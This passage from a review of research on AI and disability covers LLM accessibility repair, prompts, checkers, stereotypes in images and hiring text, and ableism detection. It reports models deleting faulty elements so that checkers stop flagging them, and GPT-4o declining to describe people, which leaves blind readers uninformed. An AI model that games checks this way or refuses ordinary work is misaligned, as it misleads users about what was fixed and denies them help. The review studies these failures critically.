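The tested sites were also unusually good, because the researchers chose the pairs from the highest-scoring quarter of each project. The meal planner without a Skill had as few faulty elements as any of the 30 (the average was about 145), yet the testers still reported between five and ten problems on it. They came from a mailing list for blind programmers and other professionals, who probably know more ways around a bad page than most people do. An ordinary blind user would likely have a harder time with an average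 generated planner than these testers did.

### When a repair creates a new fault

In several runs with the general Skill, agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden labels that no longer contained the visible words. Suppose a meal planner has a button marked "Add to plan" beside every recipe. A screen reader user who moves from button to button hears "Add to plan" 20 times and has to work out which recipe each one belongs to. An agent might try to fix this as shown in the second row below.

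| Code | Screen reader user | Voice control user who says "click Add to plan" |
|---|---|---|
| `<button>Add to plan</button>` | Has to work out which recipe it is | The software finds the button, or asks which of several |
| `<button aria-label="Schedule lentil soup">Add to plan</button>` | Knows which recipe it is | The software may find nothing |
| `<button aria-label="Add to plan: lentil soup">Add to plan</button>` | Knows which recipe it is | The software should find the button |

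The second version is better for the blind user but fails with voice control, for the same reason as the "EpochHistory" button. Testing only with blind people would therefore not expose the fault. The third version works for both because it starts with the visible words. A checker can detect some of these mismatches, and Huq and colleagues found that violations of this kind increased.

*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency, listing faults that a model added while repairing pages. In one, the model marked a section as hidden from assistive technology although it still contained buttons. A screen reader skips that section when reading the page, but the Tab key can still land on one of the buttons, where the user may hear nothing. In another, the model gave ordinary buttons the role of radio buttons without grouping them, so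 a screen reader announces a choice without identifying the options.

These repairs go wrong because the model adds ARIA code to one element without accounting for the rest of the page. Huq and colleagues recommend using native HTML elements wherever possible, because a real button or label already has the right behaviour. They also recommend rerunning the audit after each repair.

### Asking for accessibility in the prompt

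The simplest intervention is to put accessibility requirements in the prompt. In *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, Guriţă and Vatavu (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku write 40 versions of a banking app's home page. They requested half of them without accessibility requirements, and the other half with a prompt that also asked for resizable text, a contrast ratio of 4.5:1, proper headings and labels, and touch targets of 44 by 44 pixels.

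Two accessibility experts judged each page against ten WCAG criteria. On average, 58% of the pages from the plain prompt violated a given criterion, compared with 19% of those from the accessibility prompt. Violations of keyboard access fell from 80% of pages to none, although the accessibility prompt did not mention keyboards. The models also started adding skip links, which let keyboard users jump past the menu.

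A checker called MAUVE++ gave almost the opposite result, with a violation rate that rose from 15.93% to 17.32%. Its rates aren't directly comparable with the experts', because it tests for 50 criteria and can't judge some of those that the experts did. It also counted successes, and by that measure the pages from the accessibility prompt did better on structure and on showing which element has the keyboard focus. The experts' view is probably closer to what a disabled customer would experience, since adding working keyboard access matters more than a small change in the checker's rate. But no disabled person tried the pages, and the experts may have been able to guess which prompt had produced a page, because skip links appeared on every page from one prompt and none from the other.

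The same researchers got a worse result with AI design tools, which produce pictures of screens instead of working code. In *Insights and Implications of Evaluating Accessibility Compliance in AI-Generated Web Interfaces*, Guriţă and Vatavu (2025) had two experts judge 50 banking designs from five tools against five visual criteria. The violation rate rose from 21% to 28% with the accessibility prompt. Most of the increase came from designs that relied on colour alone to convey information, which went from 8% to 28%. With about 25 designs per prompt, that is a difference of only five designs, so the result shows that such prompts can fail to help but may not mean that they generally do harm.

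Both banking studies found that asking for a particular contrast ratio did not reduce contrast faults. In the study of page code, the experts found these faults on more pages when the prompt had asked for 4.5:1. The Skills, however, cut contrast faults by roughly two thirds. Newer models may account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a model can't reliably estimate a contrast ratio while writing colour codes, whereas many of the agents with Skills could run a program to calculate it.

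Follow-up requests worked better than the first prompt. Three of the five design tools fixed accessibility problems after a designer asked repeatedly, typically on the third attempt. Specific requests, such as more contrast on the navigation buttons, worked better than general ones. Follow-up requests only help people who can already recognise the problem.

### Giving the model a checker's report

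Several systems remove the need for an expert by sending a checker's findings back to the model. One is FeedA11y, from *Human or LLM*, the study in which models rewrote the interface code of ten real projects. It gives the model the results of an accessibility evaluation and asks for better code. A more elaborate system, by Aljedaani, Shaik and Aljohani (2026), has several AI agents work together to repeatedly audit and repair a generated site until the audit is satisfactory. Huq and colleagues report that both systems made the code more accessible than a plain prompt did, but that FeedA11y's model used more ARIA and made more mistakes with it.

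Coding assistants can give such feedback while a developer is still writing. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied how developers used GitHub Copilot, then built an extension for it called *CodeA11y*. The extension suggests accessible code by default, points out relevant errors, and reminds developers to replace placeholders. Checkers often miss leftover placeholders, such as alternative text that still reads "description of image". This approach still depends on a developer reading the reminders, so it suits professional teams better than the hairdresser.

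Other systems repair existing pages. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) gives the model one faulty piece of code at a time, along with the fault type, the WCAG guideline it breaks and some information about the page. If the new code still has a fault, the model gets an explanation and tries again. With GPT-4, AccessGuru fixed 204 of 250 faults in code and layout and lowered a severity-weighted fault score by 84%. The best of three earlier prompting methods fixed 141 and lowered the score by 50%.

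Fathallah and colleagues also noticed that the earlier methods sometimes removed problematic elements instead of repairing them. In one case, a piece of code with sixteen elements came back with nine. Deleting an unlabelled image removes the error a checker would report, but a blind reader still doesn't get the information. AccessGuru avoided such deletions in the team's tests. However, it doesn't yet reassemble the repaired pieces into a page, so nobody could test whether a whole page worked afterwards.

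In *WebAccessVL*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to repair accessibility faults, using 500 synthetic web pages paired with hand-corrected versions. The model reads a page's code, a screenshot and a list of faults from IBM's checker, and can repeat the process on any faults that remain. On 1,000 other pages, the best version reduced the average number of detected faults from 5.34 to 0.21. GPT-5, given written instructions but not this training, left an average of 1.68.

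It is less clear how well the repaired pages kept their original design. The paper's conclusion reports a "structural accuracy" of 90%, meaning that nine in ten repaired pages would look almost the same as the hand-corrected version, but its results table shows about 2%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this measure is too strict for accessibility repairs. A comparison of screenshots by 30 people gives them some support, though it tested only how the pages looked. Participants chose their model's version as the closest to the original in half of 390 choices, more often than GPT-5's or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

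### When do further attempts help?

Oyelayo and colleagues got more modest results when they had the model Kimi K2.5 repair 308 faulty web pages and parts of pages. One attempt reduced the average number of detected faults from 3.98 to 1.68, but it completely fixed only 26% of the files and changed the structure of about 30%. Allowing up to three attempts raised the cost by 52% without improving the results.

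Their figures also show that files that failed once usually failed again. On the first attempt, 67% of the files passed the researchers' checks. If the second attempt had had the same chance of success, another 22% of the files would have passed. Only 2% did, and 31% still failed after the third attempt.

Yet retries did help the two specialised systems, raising AccessGuru's reduction in fault score from 72% to 84% and lowering the faults per page for the best version of WebAccessVL from 0.35 to 0.21. The quality of the feedback probably explains much of the difference. Both systems identify the remaining fault for the model, and WebAccessVL also gives its location in the code. Oyelayo and colleagues attribute their result partly to feedback that was too general to act on. The design tools likewise responded better to a complaint about particular buttons than to a general request for accessibility.

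### What the checkers measure

A system that repairs pages with a checker's help will naturally do well when the same checker grades the result. The person who corrected WebAccessVL's training pages used IBM's checker, the model received its reports, and the same checker produced the final count of 0.21 faults per page. That count measures only how well the model satisfies one checker. Huq and colleagues merged three checkers to reduce their dependence on any one, and the agents did not work from the merged report.

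Even several checkers together miss errors that depend on meaning. Fathallah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code and screenshots of 16 pages, and it found 104 such errors, including uninformative alternative text. An earlier automated scan of those pages had reported no errors of this kind. The model sometimes reported errors that didn't exist, so the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. They did not compile a complete list of each page's errors, so nobody knows how many both methods missed.

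A model is not necessarily a better checker overall. Oyelayo and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 and axe-core to sort 662 files into faulty and corrected ones, with 331 of each, and describe their performance as comparable. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged files that were faulty) and recall $R$ (the share of faulty files that were flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

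Axe-core had an F1 score of 0.66 and the model 0.65, but a program that called every file faulty would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both systems flagged about nine in ten of the supposedly corrected files. The researchers acknowledge that some of those files may still have contained faults, so the test is weak evidence of how well either system can tell a good page from a bad one.

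### Who tested the results?

The table below lists the measured interventions. Their results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different pages, models and definitions of a fault.

| Intervention | Study | Change | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Skill | Huq and colleagues | Score rose from 88.06 to 92.13 | Three checkers and three blind testers |
| Prompt for page code | Guriţă and Vatavu | Violation rate fell from 58% to 19% (experts) or rose from 15.93% to 17.32% (checker) | Two experts and one checker |
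| Prompt for static designs | Guriţă and Vatavu | Violation rate rose from 21% to 28% | Two experts |
| AccessGuru | Fathallah and colleagues | Fixed 204 of 250 faults in code and layout, and 53 of 55 errors of meaning | One checker for code and layout, two annotators for meaning |
| WebAccessVL | Zheng and colleagues | Faults per page fell from 5.34 to 0.21 | One checker, and 30 people for appearance only |
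| Repair with Kimi K2.5 | Oyelayo and colleagues | Faults per file fell from 3.98 to 1.68 | One checker |

The studies with the least human testing report the largest improvements. Those improvements may still be real, and a model that adds hundreds of missing labels has probably helped somebody. But some of the results sound as if disabled people had confirmed them. For example, Zheng and colleagues report that their model fixed 98.2% of the violations that affect people with motor impairments. They got this figure by assigning each type of violation to a disability group and counting how many the checker no longer found. It doesn't show whether people with motor impairments could use the repaired interfaces.

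User testing is also uncommon in the wider field. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* reviews 33 studies that appeared before December 2025. Nine included people whom the review identifies as disabled, usually no more than about 20 per study. These participants were blind or had low vision, except for three who were deaf or hard of hearing. Other studies relied on students, developers or the researchers themselves, and about a third reported no participants.

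The review lists no participants with motor or cognitive disabilities. A keyboard user like Ana could have told the researchers whether getting through a repaired page still takes 60 presses of the Tab key. Someone who uses voice control would have noticed the renamed "Add to plan" button within minutes.

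## Do safeguards reduce stereotypes in generated text and images?

WCAG has no success criterion for stereotypes, so researchers must define them before testing safeguards against them. In tests so far, written instructions have usually made models stereotype disabled people less, though the reduction was much larger for some disabilities than for others. A one-page lesson also made people somewhat less willing to use stereotyped pictures. AI feedback on the same pictures had no measurable effect, and it missed many of the stereotypes.

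### Stereotypes in pictures

If the hairdresser asks an image model for a picture of a disabled customer for her booking page, she might get an old man in a wheelchair, looking sadly out of a window. In 2024, Kelly Avery Mack and other researchers reported 17 stereotypes that people with various disabilities had found in AI-generated images. Some of these are noticeable only across many images. One picture of a wheelchair user is fine, but a model that draws a wheelchair whenever someone asks for "a disabled person" leaves out most disabled people.

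Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, condensed the stereotypes that can appear in a single image into four groups:

- images that invite pity because the person looks sad or in pain
- extreme images, such as bionic bodies, superheroes or exaggerated faces
- images centred on hospitals, illness or the afterlife
- images that get assistive technology wrong or show the device more than the person

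Even trained coders can disagree about how to label these images. Two of the researchers labelled the same images and agreed well on three of the groups, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.74 to 0.79. For images about healthcare and death, kappa was only 0.37.

More recent image models still produce such pictures. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, generated 119,680 images with 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini and Google's Nano Banana. With every model, prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person mostly produced wheelchairs. Blind people often wore blindfolds, which real blind people have no use for. The researchers also measured who appeared in the pictures, with the ratio

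$$R_{i,g} = \frac{f_{i,g}}{f_{i,\text{baseline}}}$$

where $f_{i,g}$ is how often people of identity $i$ appear in images of disability group $g$, and $f_{i,\text{baseline}}$ is how often they appear when the prompt mentions no disability. For old white women, the ratio was 11.4 in images of a "disabled" person and 19.6 in images of a "mobility impaired" person. Another AI model estimated everyone's age, gender and race, so these figures are approximate.

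### Stereotypes in hiring conversations

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of harms in generated text. They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, write conversations in which two managers discuss a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. One of the 47 candidate profiles mentioned no identity, and the others mentioned blindness, cerebral palsy or autism, alone or combined with gender, nationality or caste. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820. An LLM then checked each conversation for eight harms.

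| Harm | What it covers | Example from the conversations, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Treating everyone with a disability as alike | Being blind would make him more careful |
| Infantilisation | Doubting someone's competence or independence | How would he keep an eye on the pupils? |
| Technoableism | Treating technology as the way to "fix" a disability | With the right tools, they can match anyone's productivity |
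| Anticipated ableism | Giving weight to other people's expected prejudice | Parents might be unsure about a blind teacher |
| Ability saviourism | Offering help that nobody has asked for | We could give him an assistant |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring someone for their identity instead of their qualifications | Pupils would find the candidate's background inspiring |
| Superhumanisation | Attributing extraordinary ability to an identity | An autistic developer might write code without bugs |
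| Tokenism | Valuing someone mainly for diversity goals | This hire would improve our diversity |

At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity. Tokenism, anticipated ableism and inspiration porn were 40 to 58 times as common when the candidate was disabled. The models were most likely to describe autistic candidates as superhuman, and they were more likely to portray a candidate's competence as dependent on technology if the candidate was blind. The last three harms in the table can also affect people who are not disabled. These harms increased by a further 10% to 51% on average when a disabled candidate was also, for instance, a woman or a Dalit (a member of a caste group historically confined to stigmatised work). Adding a dominant identity, such as being a man, increased them by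 only 6%.

These figures show that the models readily produce ableist talk, but they don't measure how often a hiring tool would treat a disabled applicant unfairly. The prompt told two fictional managers about the candidate's disability, and a realistic conversation between managers may well contain prejudice. Some of the definitions are also broad and could cover reasonable statements, such as a blind programmer saying that they are as productive as anyone with the right tools. The definitions all refer to a disability or another marginalised identity, yet 43% of the conversations about candidates with no stated identity were counted as containing a harm. Some of those were probably false positives.

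The measure would also be a poor test of safeguards that reduce a harm without eliminating it, because it counts each harm as either present or absent. A safeguard could remove nine of ten patronising remarks from a conversation without changing that conversation's score.

### A lesson and an AI checker

Developers can try to stop a model from producing stereotypes, or they can help people notice them when choosing which output to use. Mack and colleagues tested the latter approach with 103 adults in the United States, 35 of whom said they were disabled. Participants imagined preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. They viewed ten images from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image model, eight of which contained stereotypes. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each image and how well it represented the disabled person. After a reminder that AI tools make mistakes, they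 rated the same images again and could see and change their earlier answers.

Before the second round, about half of the participants read a one-page lesson that explained the four groups of stereotypes with example images. About half, chosen independently, saw AI feedback below each image, so participants could receive both kinds of help, one or neither. To produce the feedback, GPT-4o mini checked the image for each group of stereotypes and either briefly described what it found or reported that it had found nothing.

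The table shows the estimated effects on ratings of the stereotyped images. Each number is a change in the log odds of giving a higher rating, compared with the change among people who did not get that help.

| | Willingness to use the image | How well it represents the person |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | −0.62 (p = 0.01) | −0.48 (p = 0.06) |
| AI feedback | −0.16 (p = 0.52) | −0.03 (p = 0.90) |
| Extra effect of combining them | +0.10 (p = 0.78) | −0.08 (p = 0.82) |

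The lesson multiplied the odds of a higher willingness rating for stereotyped images by $e^{-0.62} \approx 0.54$. Average willingness fell by 0.6 points in both groups, from 3.8 to 3.2 among people who had only the lesson and from 4.2 to 3.6 among those who also got AI feedback. Willingness hardly changed for images without stereotypes, so the lesson didn't put people off pictures of disabled people in general.

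The lesson's effect on ratings of representation was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the effect on what people would use, and nearly as large. The results therefore don't show that the lesson changed what people would use without changing what they thought of it. A larger experiment might well have found both effects.

A drop of 0.6 points is modest, given that participants rated the images within minutes of reading which features to look for and never had to replace an image they rejected. The hairdresser, who has one usable picture and wants to finish her website, might judge it less strictly.

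The lesson also made people less confident in their own judgement. Mack and colleagues suggest that participants had been more confident before they understood how complex the subject was. If so, the lower confidence is a good sign, though it could also make people more likely to rely on an AI checker.

### When the checker is wrong

GPT-4o mini agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time on whether an image contained a given stereotype. Even a program that never reported a stereotype could have agreed with them on up to 80% of the images, because each stereotype appeared in at least 10 of the 50.

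The results for whole images are more informative. The researchers had found at least one stereotype in 40 of the 50 images, and the AI reported none in 17 of these. It also reported stereotypes in 2 of the 10 images that had none. As a result, 25 images carried the message that the AI had detected no stereotypes, and 17 of those messages were wrong. The share of wrong messages would be smaller in a collection with fewer stereotyped images, but the AI would still miss about four in ten of the stereotyped images.

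Participants often followed the AI's feedback when it was wrong. They changed their ratings to match the feedback in 54.5% of cases where the AI had missed a stereotype and in 50.7% of cases where it had reported one that the researchers did not see. One disabled participant gave a stereotyped image a better rating for representation because the AI had found no stereotypes, even while remarking that AI can make mistakes. The same person lowered their rating of an unobjectionable image by three points after reading the AI's comment.

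Yet 40 of the 52 people who saw the AI feedback called it helpful or very helpful, compared with 45 of 52 for the lesson. A company that judged the two safeguards by user satisfaction would have thought both worked. Mack and colleagues recommend showing such feedback only if the model is fairly accurate. A newer model might do much better than GPT-4o mini, but user ratings can't show whether it does if users don't know when the model is wrong.

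### People who "look disabled"

Accurate feedback would not have persuaded everyone, because many participants wanted the person in the picture to look disabled. Some were willing to accept a stereotype to achieve this. One participant rejected a picture of someone with epilepsy because the person pictured looked "strong and confident". Among the images without stereotypes, the lowest-rated one showed a person with bipolar disorder in a grocery store, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough. A participant in the follow-up interviews thought it unrealistic to show a disabled person using a computer without help.

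Disabled people in earlier research mostly wanted ordinary scenes instead of tragic or heroic ones. In the experiment, disabled participants also tended to rate stereotyped images lower than other participants did, although there were too few of them for a statistical comparison. But one thought a stereotype was worth using if it made the disability visible. An interviewee with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected an image because the person looked peaceful, and kept trying until she got one that showed the anger and stress she knew. The AI feedback then flagged her choice as inviting pity, but she disagreed.

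Her case shows why a rule such as "never show a disabled person looking unhappy" would be too crude. A picture of someone in distress might suit an article about trauma but would not suit a hairdresser's website. Mack and colleagues point out that designers can also show a disability through sign language, accurately drawn equipment or a caption.

### Trying to prompt a stereotype away

Users who recognise a stereotype still have to generate a better picture. Mack and colleagues watched ten people try this in 90-minute sessions, with the lesson and AI feedback available. Together they generated 119 images, including pictures of blind people and people with a limb difference.

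More detailed prompts sometimes helped. Asking for "a person with one arm" produced people in casts and slings, so one participant asked for a prosthetic arm instead. Another participant expected an image of a neurodivergent drummer to show someone young and male, and it did. The participant then asked for a grandmother with sensitive hearing playing in her first orchestra concert.

But a more detailed prompt requires knowledge that many people lack. One participant wanted a blind man to have a white cane instead of a wheeled walker, but didn't know what either was called. Another had learned from a blind client that blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for a picture of a blind woman doing this, but after five images without the finger in the glass, she said "maybe it's not a thing" and began to doubt what she had correctly believed.

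Lichtenberg and colleagues tested simple changes to prompts on a much larger scale. They added an age, gender or race to some prompts, and a place or an activity, such as reading a book, to others. They scored each image by how close it was to words associated with warmth, such as "friendly", or competence, such as "confident". Naming an activity raised competence scores most, while adding an age, gender or race mainly raised warmth scores. But the range of images remained narrow, and the researchers call the improvements limited. No disabled people rated the images. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and Zavolokina (2026) also tried several ways to reduce bias in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, but imbalances persisted.

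Some automated checks could even favour stereotypes. A common way to test whether an image matches its prompt is to convert both into lists of numbers and multiply them:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = \mathbf{I}^{\top}\mathbf{T}$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the image and $\mathbf{T}$ is the text. Lichtenberg and colleagues sorted their images into ten groups by appearance. The two groups full of wheelchairs had the highest average scores (0.24 and 0.22), while a group showing people studying and working averaged 0.16. If the hairdresser's software generated ten pictures of "a disabled customer" and kept the highest-scoring one, that picture would probably show a wheelchair.

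### Telling a hiring model to be fair

Written instructions have had clearer effects on text. An early test by Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, used the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled computer science student. They made a second version with four extra disability-related items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. GPT-4 then ranked the two versions for a real research job. The longer CV was otherwise identical, so it should have ranked higher every time.

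The researchers repeated this ten times for each of five disabilities and for "disability" in general. They then gave the same task to a customised GPT-4 instructed to draw on knowledge of disability justice, avoid assumptions and advocate for inclusive hiring. The researchers call this "training", though it consisted only of such instructions.

| Disability named in the CV | Wins out of 10, ordinary GPT-4 | Wins out of 10, with instructions |
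|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The overall improvement is large, but only the results for deafness and disability in general were individually statistically significant. With ten trials each, the gains for blindness, cerebral palsy and autism could be due to chance. The CV that mentioned depression did no better. A company that looked only at the total might conclude that the problem was mostly solved, while its software still ranked CVs mentioning autism or depression below weaker versions of the same CVs.

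GPT-4's explanations for its rankings described the research in the longer CVs as narrower, though the research was the same, and presented advocacy as a distraction from technical work. They called the disability-related activities "commendable", a word they never used about the shorter CV. The instructions made such reasoning less common but did not eliminate it. Glazko and colleagues, who are disabled, write that they would be dismayed if readers thought the instructions adequately dealt with the bias.

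Their test also can't distinguish a fairer model from one that favours any CV that mentions a disability. The CV with the disability items was always the stronger one, so a program that simply picked the CV with those items would have scored 60 out of 60. Since the model had instructions to advocate for inclusive hiring, a further test should include pairs in which the CV without those items is stronger.

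### Telling a model to describe what it sees

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026), the largest recent test of instructions, asked 15 models to describe people in 200 realistic synthetic images of work or leisure. Each model first simply described the person, then did so nine more times "considering they may have" a disability from one of nine categories. Nothing in the images indicated a disability, so a faithful description should have stayed much the same.

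In the researchers' example, the ordinary description shows a person working at a computer in a tidy, calm office. When the prompt mentions mental health, the description instead shows a withdrawn, tense person in lighting that suggests emotional strain. Another LLM compared each pair of descriptions and recorded unsupported inferences and stereotypes. Disabled annotators checked a sample of its decisions and mostly agreed with them.

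Panda and colleagues then repeated the test with a written instruction meant to prevent such descriptions. The table shows the results for five of the models. The last column counts descriptions that a classifier rated at least 5% less favourable to the person than the ordinary description.

| Model | Unsupported inferences | Stereotypes | Less favourable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39% → 4% | 0.2% → 0% | 91% → 84% |
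| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% → 1% | 4% → 0% | 83% → 54% |
| Grok 4 | 37% → 1% | 0.2% → 0% | 82% → 50% |
| Aya Vision | 75% → 12% | 10% → 0.1% | 92% → 76% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% → 32% | 0.3% → 0% | 77% → 68% |

The fall in unsupported inferences is impressive given how little effort it takes to add the instruction. The models seldom produced open stereotypes even without it, so there were fewer to reduce. The smaller change in the last column may partly reflect the classifier's sensitivity to words like "disorder".

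GPT-4o produced no stereotypes, with or without the instruction, but in about 41% of cases it partly or wholly declined to describe the person. Declining can look like a successful safeguard because it avoids stereotypes, but it fails blind readers, who would not learn what was in the picture.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The original prompt practically encouraged the model to speculate by telling it to consider a disability that nobody could see, so an instruction not to speculate could easily improve the output. The judge also read only the text, and so could not tell whether either description matched the image.

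Panda and colleagues also trained two small models with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of descriptions to make a model more likely to produce one than the other. Whenever the judge flagged the description that mentioned a disability, the training made the ordinary description more likely. They report larger and steadier improvements than with the instruction. However, as with WebAccessVL and IBM's checker, the same judge guided the training and graded the results.

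The training may also teach a model to leave out disability altogether, which is right when a picture shows none. But if a photograph shows a woman signing to a friend or a man using a white cane, a blind reader may want to know. The test did not include such pictures, and the researchers list them as future work.

Evidence for chatbots is more limited. In *AccessEval*, Panda and colleagues mention a preliminary experiment in which prompts that drew attention to disability improved the answers.

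### Can a model recognise ableism?

A validation gate could look for any stereotypes that instructions don't prevent. Developers might use toxicity classifiers for this, since many websites already use them to score text for rudeness, hatred or threats. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared three of these classifiers with disabled people's judgements of 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. On a ten-point scale, disabled people gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07, compared with 3.34 from Google's Perspective, 3.39 from Microsoft's classifier and 4.03 from OpenAI's.

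The classifiers did even worse on the generated hiring conversations in *ABLEIST*. Phutane and colleagues ran Perspective, Detoxify and moderation tools from OpenAI and Microsoft on them, and none flagged a single conversation. A polite discussion of whether parents would accept a blind teacher contains no insults for these tools to detect, so a developer who relied on one of them to filter out ableism would miss conversations like this.

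General-purpose LLMs do better. The table shows how people and four models from 2024 rated the ableism of the comments in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*.

| Rater | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
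| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

For a gate, the difference between the two averages matters more than their level, because a developer can lower the gate's rejection threshold if Gemini scores everything too low. By this measure, GPT-4 separated the comments about as well as disabled people did, and better than non-disabled people did. Unlike the people, the models had no definition of ableism to work from.

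However, a model that does well on average can still badly misjudge individual comments. For example, one commenter told an autistic person to see autism as a gift that makes people smart. Disabled raters gave this comment an average toxicity score of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Models were generally worse at judging such well-meant remarks than open abuse, and chatbots are far more likely to produce well-meant remarks of this kind.

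The models also overestimated the ableism in some comments. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them today. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0, perhaps because it contained the slur. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in four models tested on ableism towards autistic people. These models recognised language about autism but tended to react to keywords, whereas human annotators considered the context, the speaker and the words' possible effect.

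A model can also use a gate's explanations to correct its text, so their quality matters. Phutane and colleagues asked 40 disabled people to assess models' explanations, and many found them vague, clinical or judgemental. For example, when a commenter claimed that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light, Claude objected only in general terms, saying the comment misunderstood disability. A disabled participant explained that many blind people have some sight. The participant's explanation would be much more useful to a model correcting its own text, because it identifies the error.

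A detector built for one task can be more accurate. For *ABLEIST*, three of the researchers refined the definitions with four disabled experts, then labelled 165 of the conversations by hand. They tested models against these labels using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding a harm and for recognising its absence. A chat version of GPT-5 scored from 0.75 for anticipated ableism to 0.97 for tokenism, and from 0.78 to 0.88 on 60 further conversations. If half of the conversations contain a harm and the errors are evenly split, a score of 0.75 means the model mislabels a quarter of the conversations.

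More reasoning did not help, and often made the results worse. Phutane and colleagues also trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on GPT-5's labels. It did about as well, although its score for ability saviourism fell from 0.93 to 0.71 on the further conversations. They released it so that others can filter text cheaply. Its training conversations were all about hiring, so it might not detect that a chatbot has left the concerts out of Ana's weekend.

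Even a perfect detector of these eight harms would be hard to use to filter text, because the models' conversations about disabled candidates almost always contained at least one. A system that rejected all such text would repeatedly generate new versions and rarely accept one. Developers would have to decide which harms justify rejecting a text, and whether those include a remark that a blind programmer can do the job with the right tools.

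## What does co-design with disabled people contribute?

In co-design, disabled people help make design decisions instead of only answering questions or trying out the result. For example, they help decide which remarks a hiring tool should reject, or which details an assistant must keep when it simplifies the refund rules for a train ticket. They have caught errors that outsiders and models missed. It is less clear whether co-designed templates, such as those that Jerry and colleagues describe, work better than templates that experts write alone.

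### Turning a need into a rule

Researchers can write a template for readers like Tom without those readers' help. One in *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (2025) instructs a model to rewrite sentences for "people with intellectual disabilities and difficulties in reading comprehension". The model must use very short, direct sentences, add no new information, and keep dates and exact numbers. Keeping exact numbers would help preserve the 48-hour deadline in Tom's refund rules.

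Suppose a train company wants to develop such a template with people who have intellectual disabilities. The process could have six steps:

1. The company recruits and pays people with intellectual disabilities who buy train tickets. Before they start, it agrees with them which decisions are theirs.
2. The group reads several simplified versions of real refund rules, some with deliberate mistakes, and each person explains what they would do next. If Tom would cancel the night before, the group has found a missing deadline.
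3. The group turns people's comments into rules and records the reason for each rule.
4. A developer writes the rules into the template, runs it on new tickets and brings back the results.
5. The group accepts the template or asks for changes.
6. The company and the group agree who can change the template later and how other passengers can report a problem.

The table shows how invented comments could settle four kinds of decision.

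| Decision | What a participant might say | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I didn't know there was a time limit." | Put every deadline before the action it limits |
| Default | "I want to see the real rules too." | Show the original text beside the simple version |
| What the system may infer | "I travel on my own." | A preference for simple text must not change which tickets the system offers |
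| When to ask | "Don't guess which ticket I've got." | If the ticket type is missing, ask before answering |

Needs can get lost in the fourth step, even when participants write the prompts themselves. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), 14 people designed health interfaces with generative AI. One of them discussed badges, explanations of the measurements, a workout tracker and adaptive workout plans, but prompted only for the tracker. The study attributes such losses partly to the time and effort each further prompt took. The group therefore needs to check the output against its original list as well as approve the template's wording.

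Support workers and relatives also have useful knowledge, but they may answer in place of the person they support. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), researchers held separate workshops for mental health service users and the peer specialists who work with them, so that each group could speak freely.

### Interviews, tests and stand-ins

Researchers can also learn a lot from disabled people without sharing decisions with them. Ryskeldiev summarises six studies of online marketplaces from 2022 to 2025 that mostly used interviews or prototype tests. In one, eight of 12 low-vision people in Japan reported trouble with sellers' photos. Eight had trouble packing items, for instance in choosing a box of the right size, a problem that no check of the website's code would have found.

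The prototypes also helped people. Fifteen screen reader users rated the rebuilt, text-only shopping pages 5.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.14 for the original site. The median task time fell from about 130 seconds to about 25, although generating a page took between one and five minutes. Four blind or low-vision people centred product photos better with an audio guide, missing the centre by an average of 46 pixels, compared with 127 with the ordinary camera. Ten people aged 65 to 76 all listed an item for sale with the help of a chatbot, but that chatbot followed fixed rules and did not generate anything.

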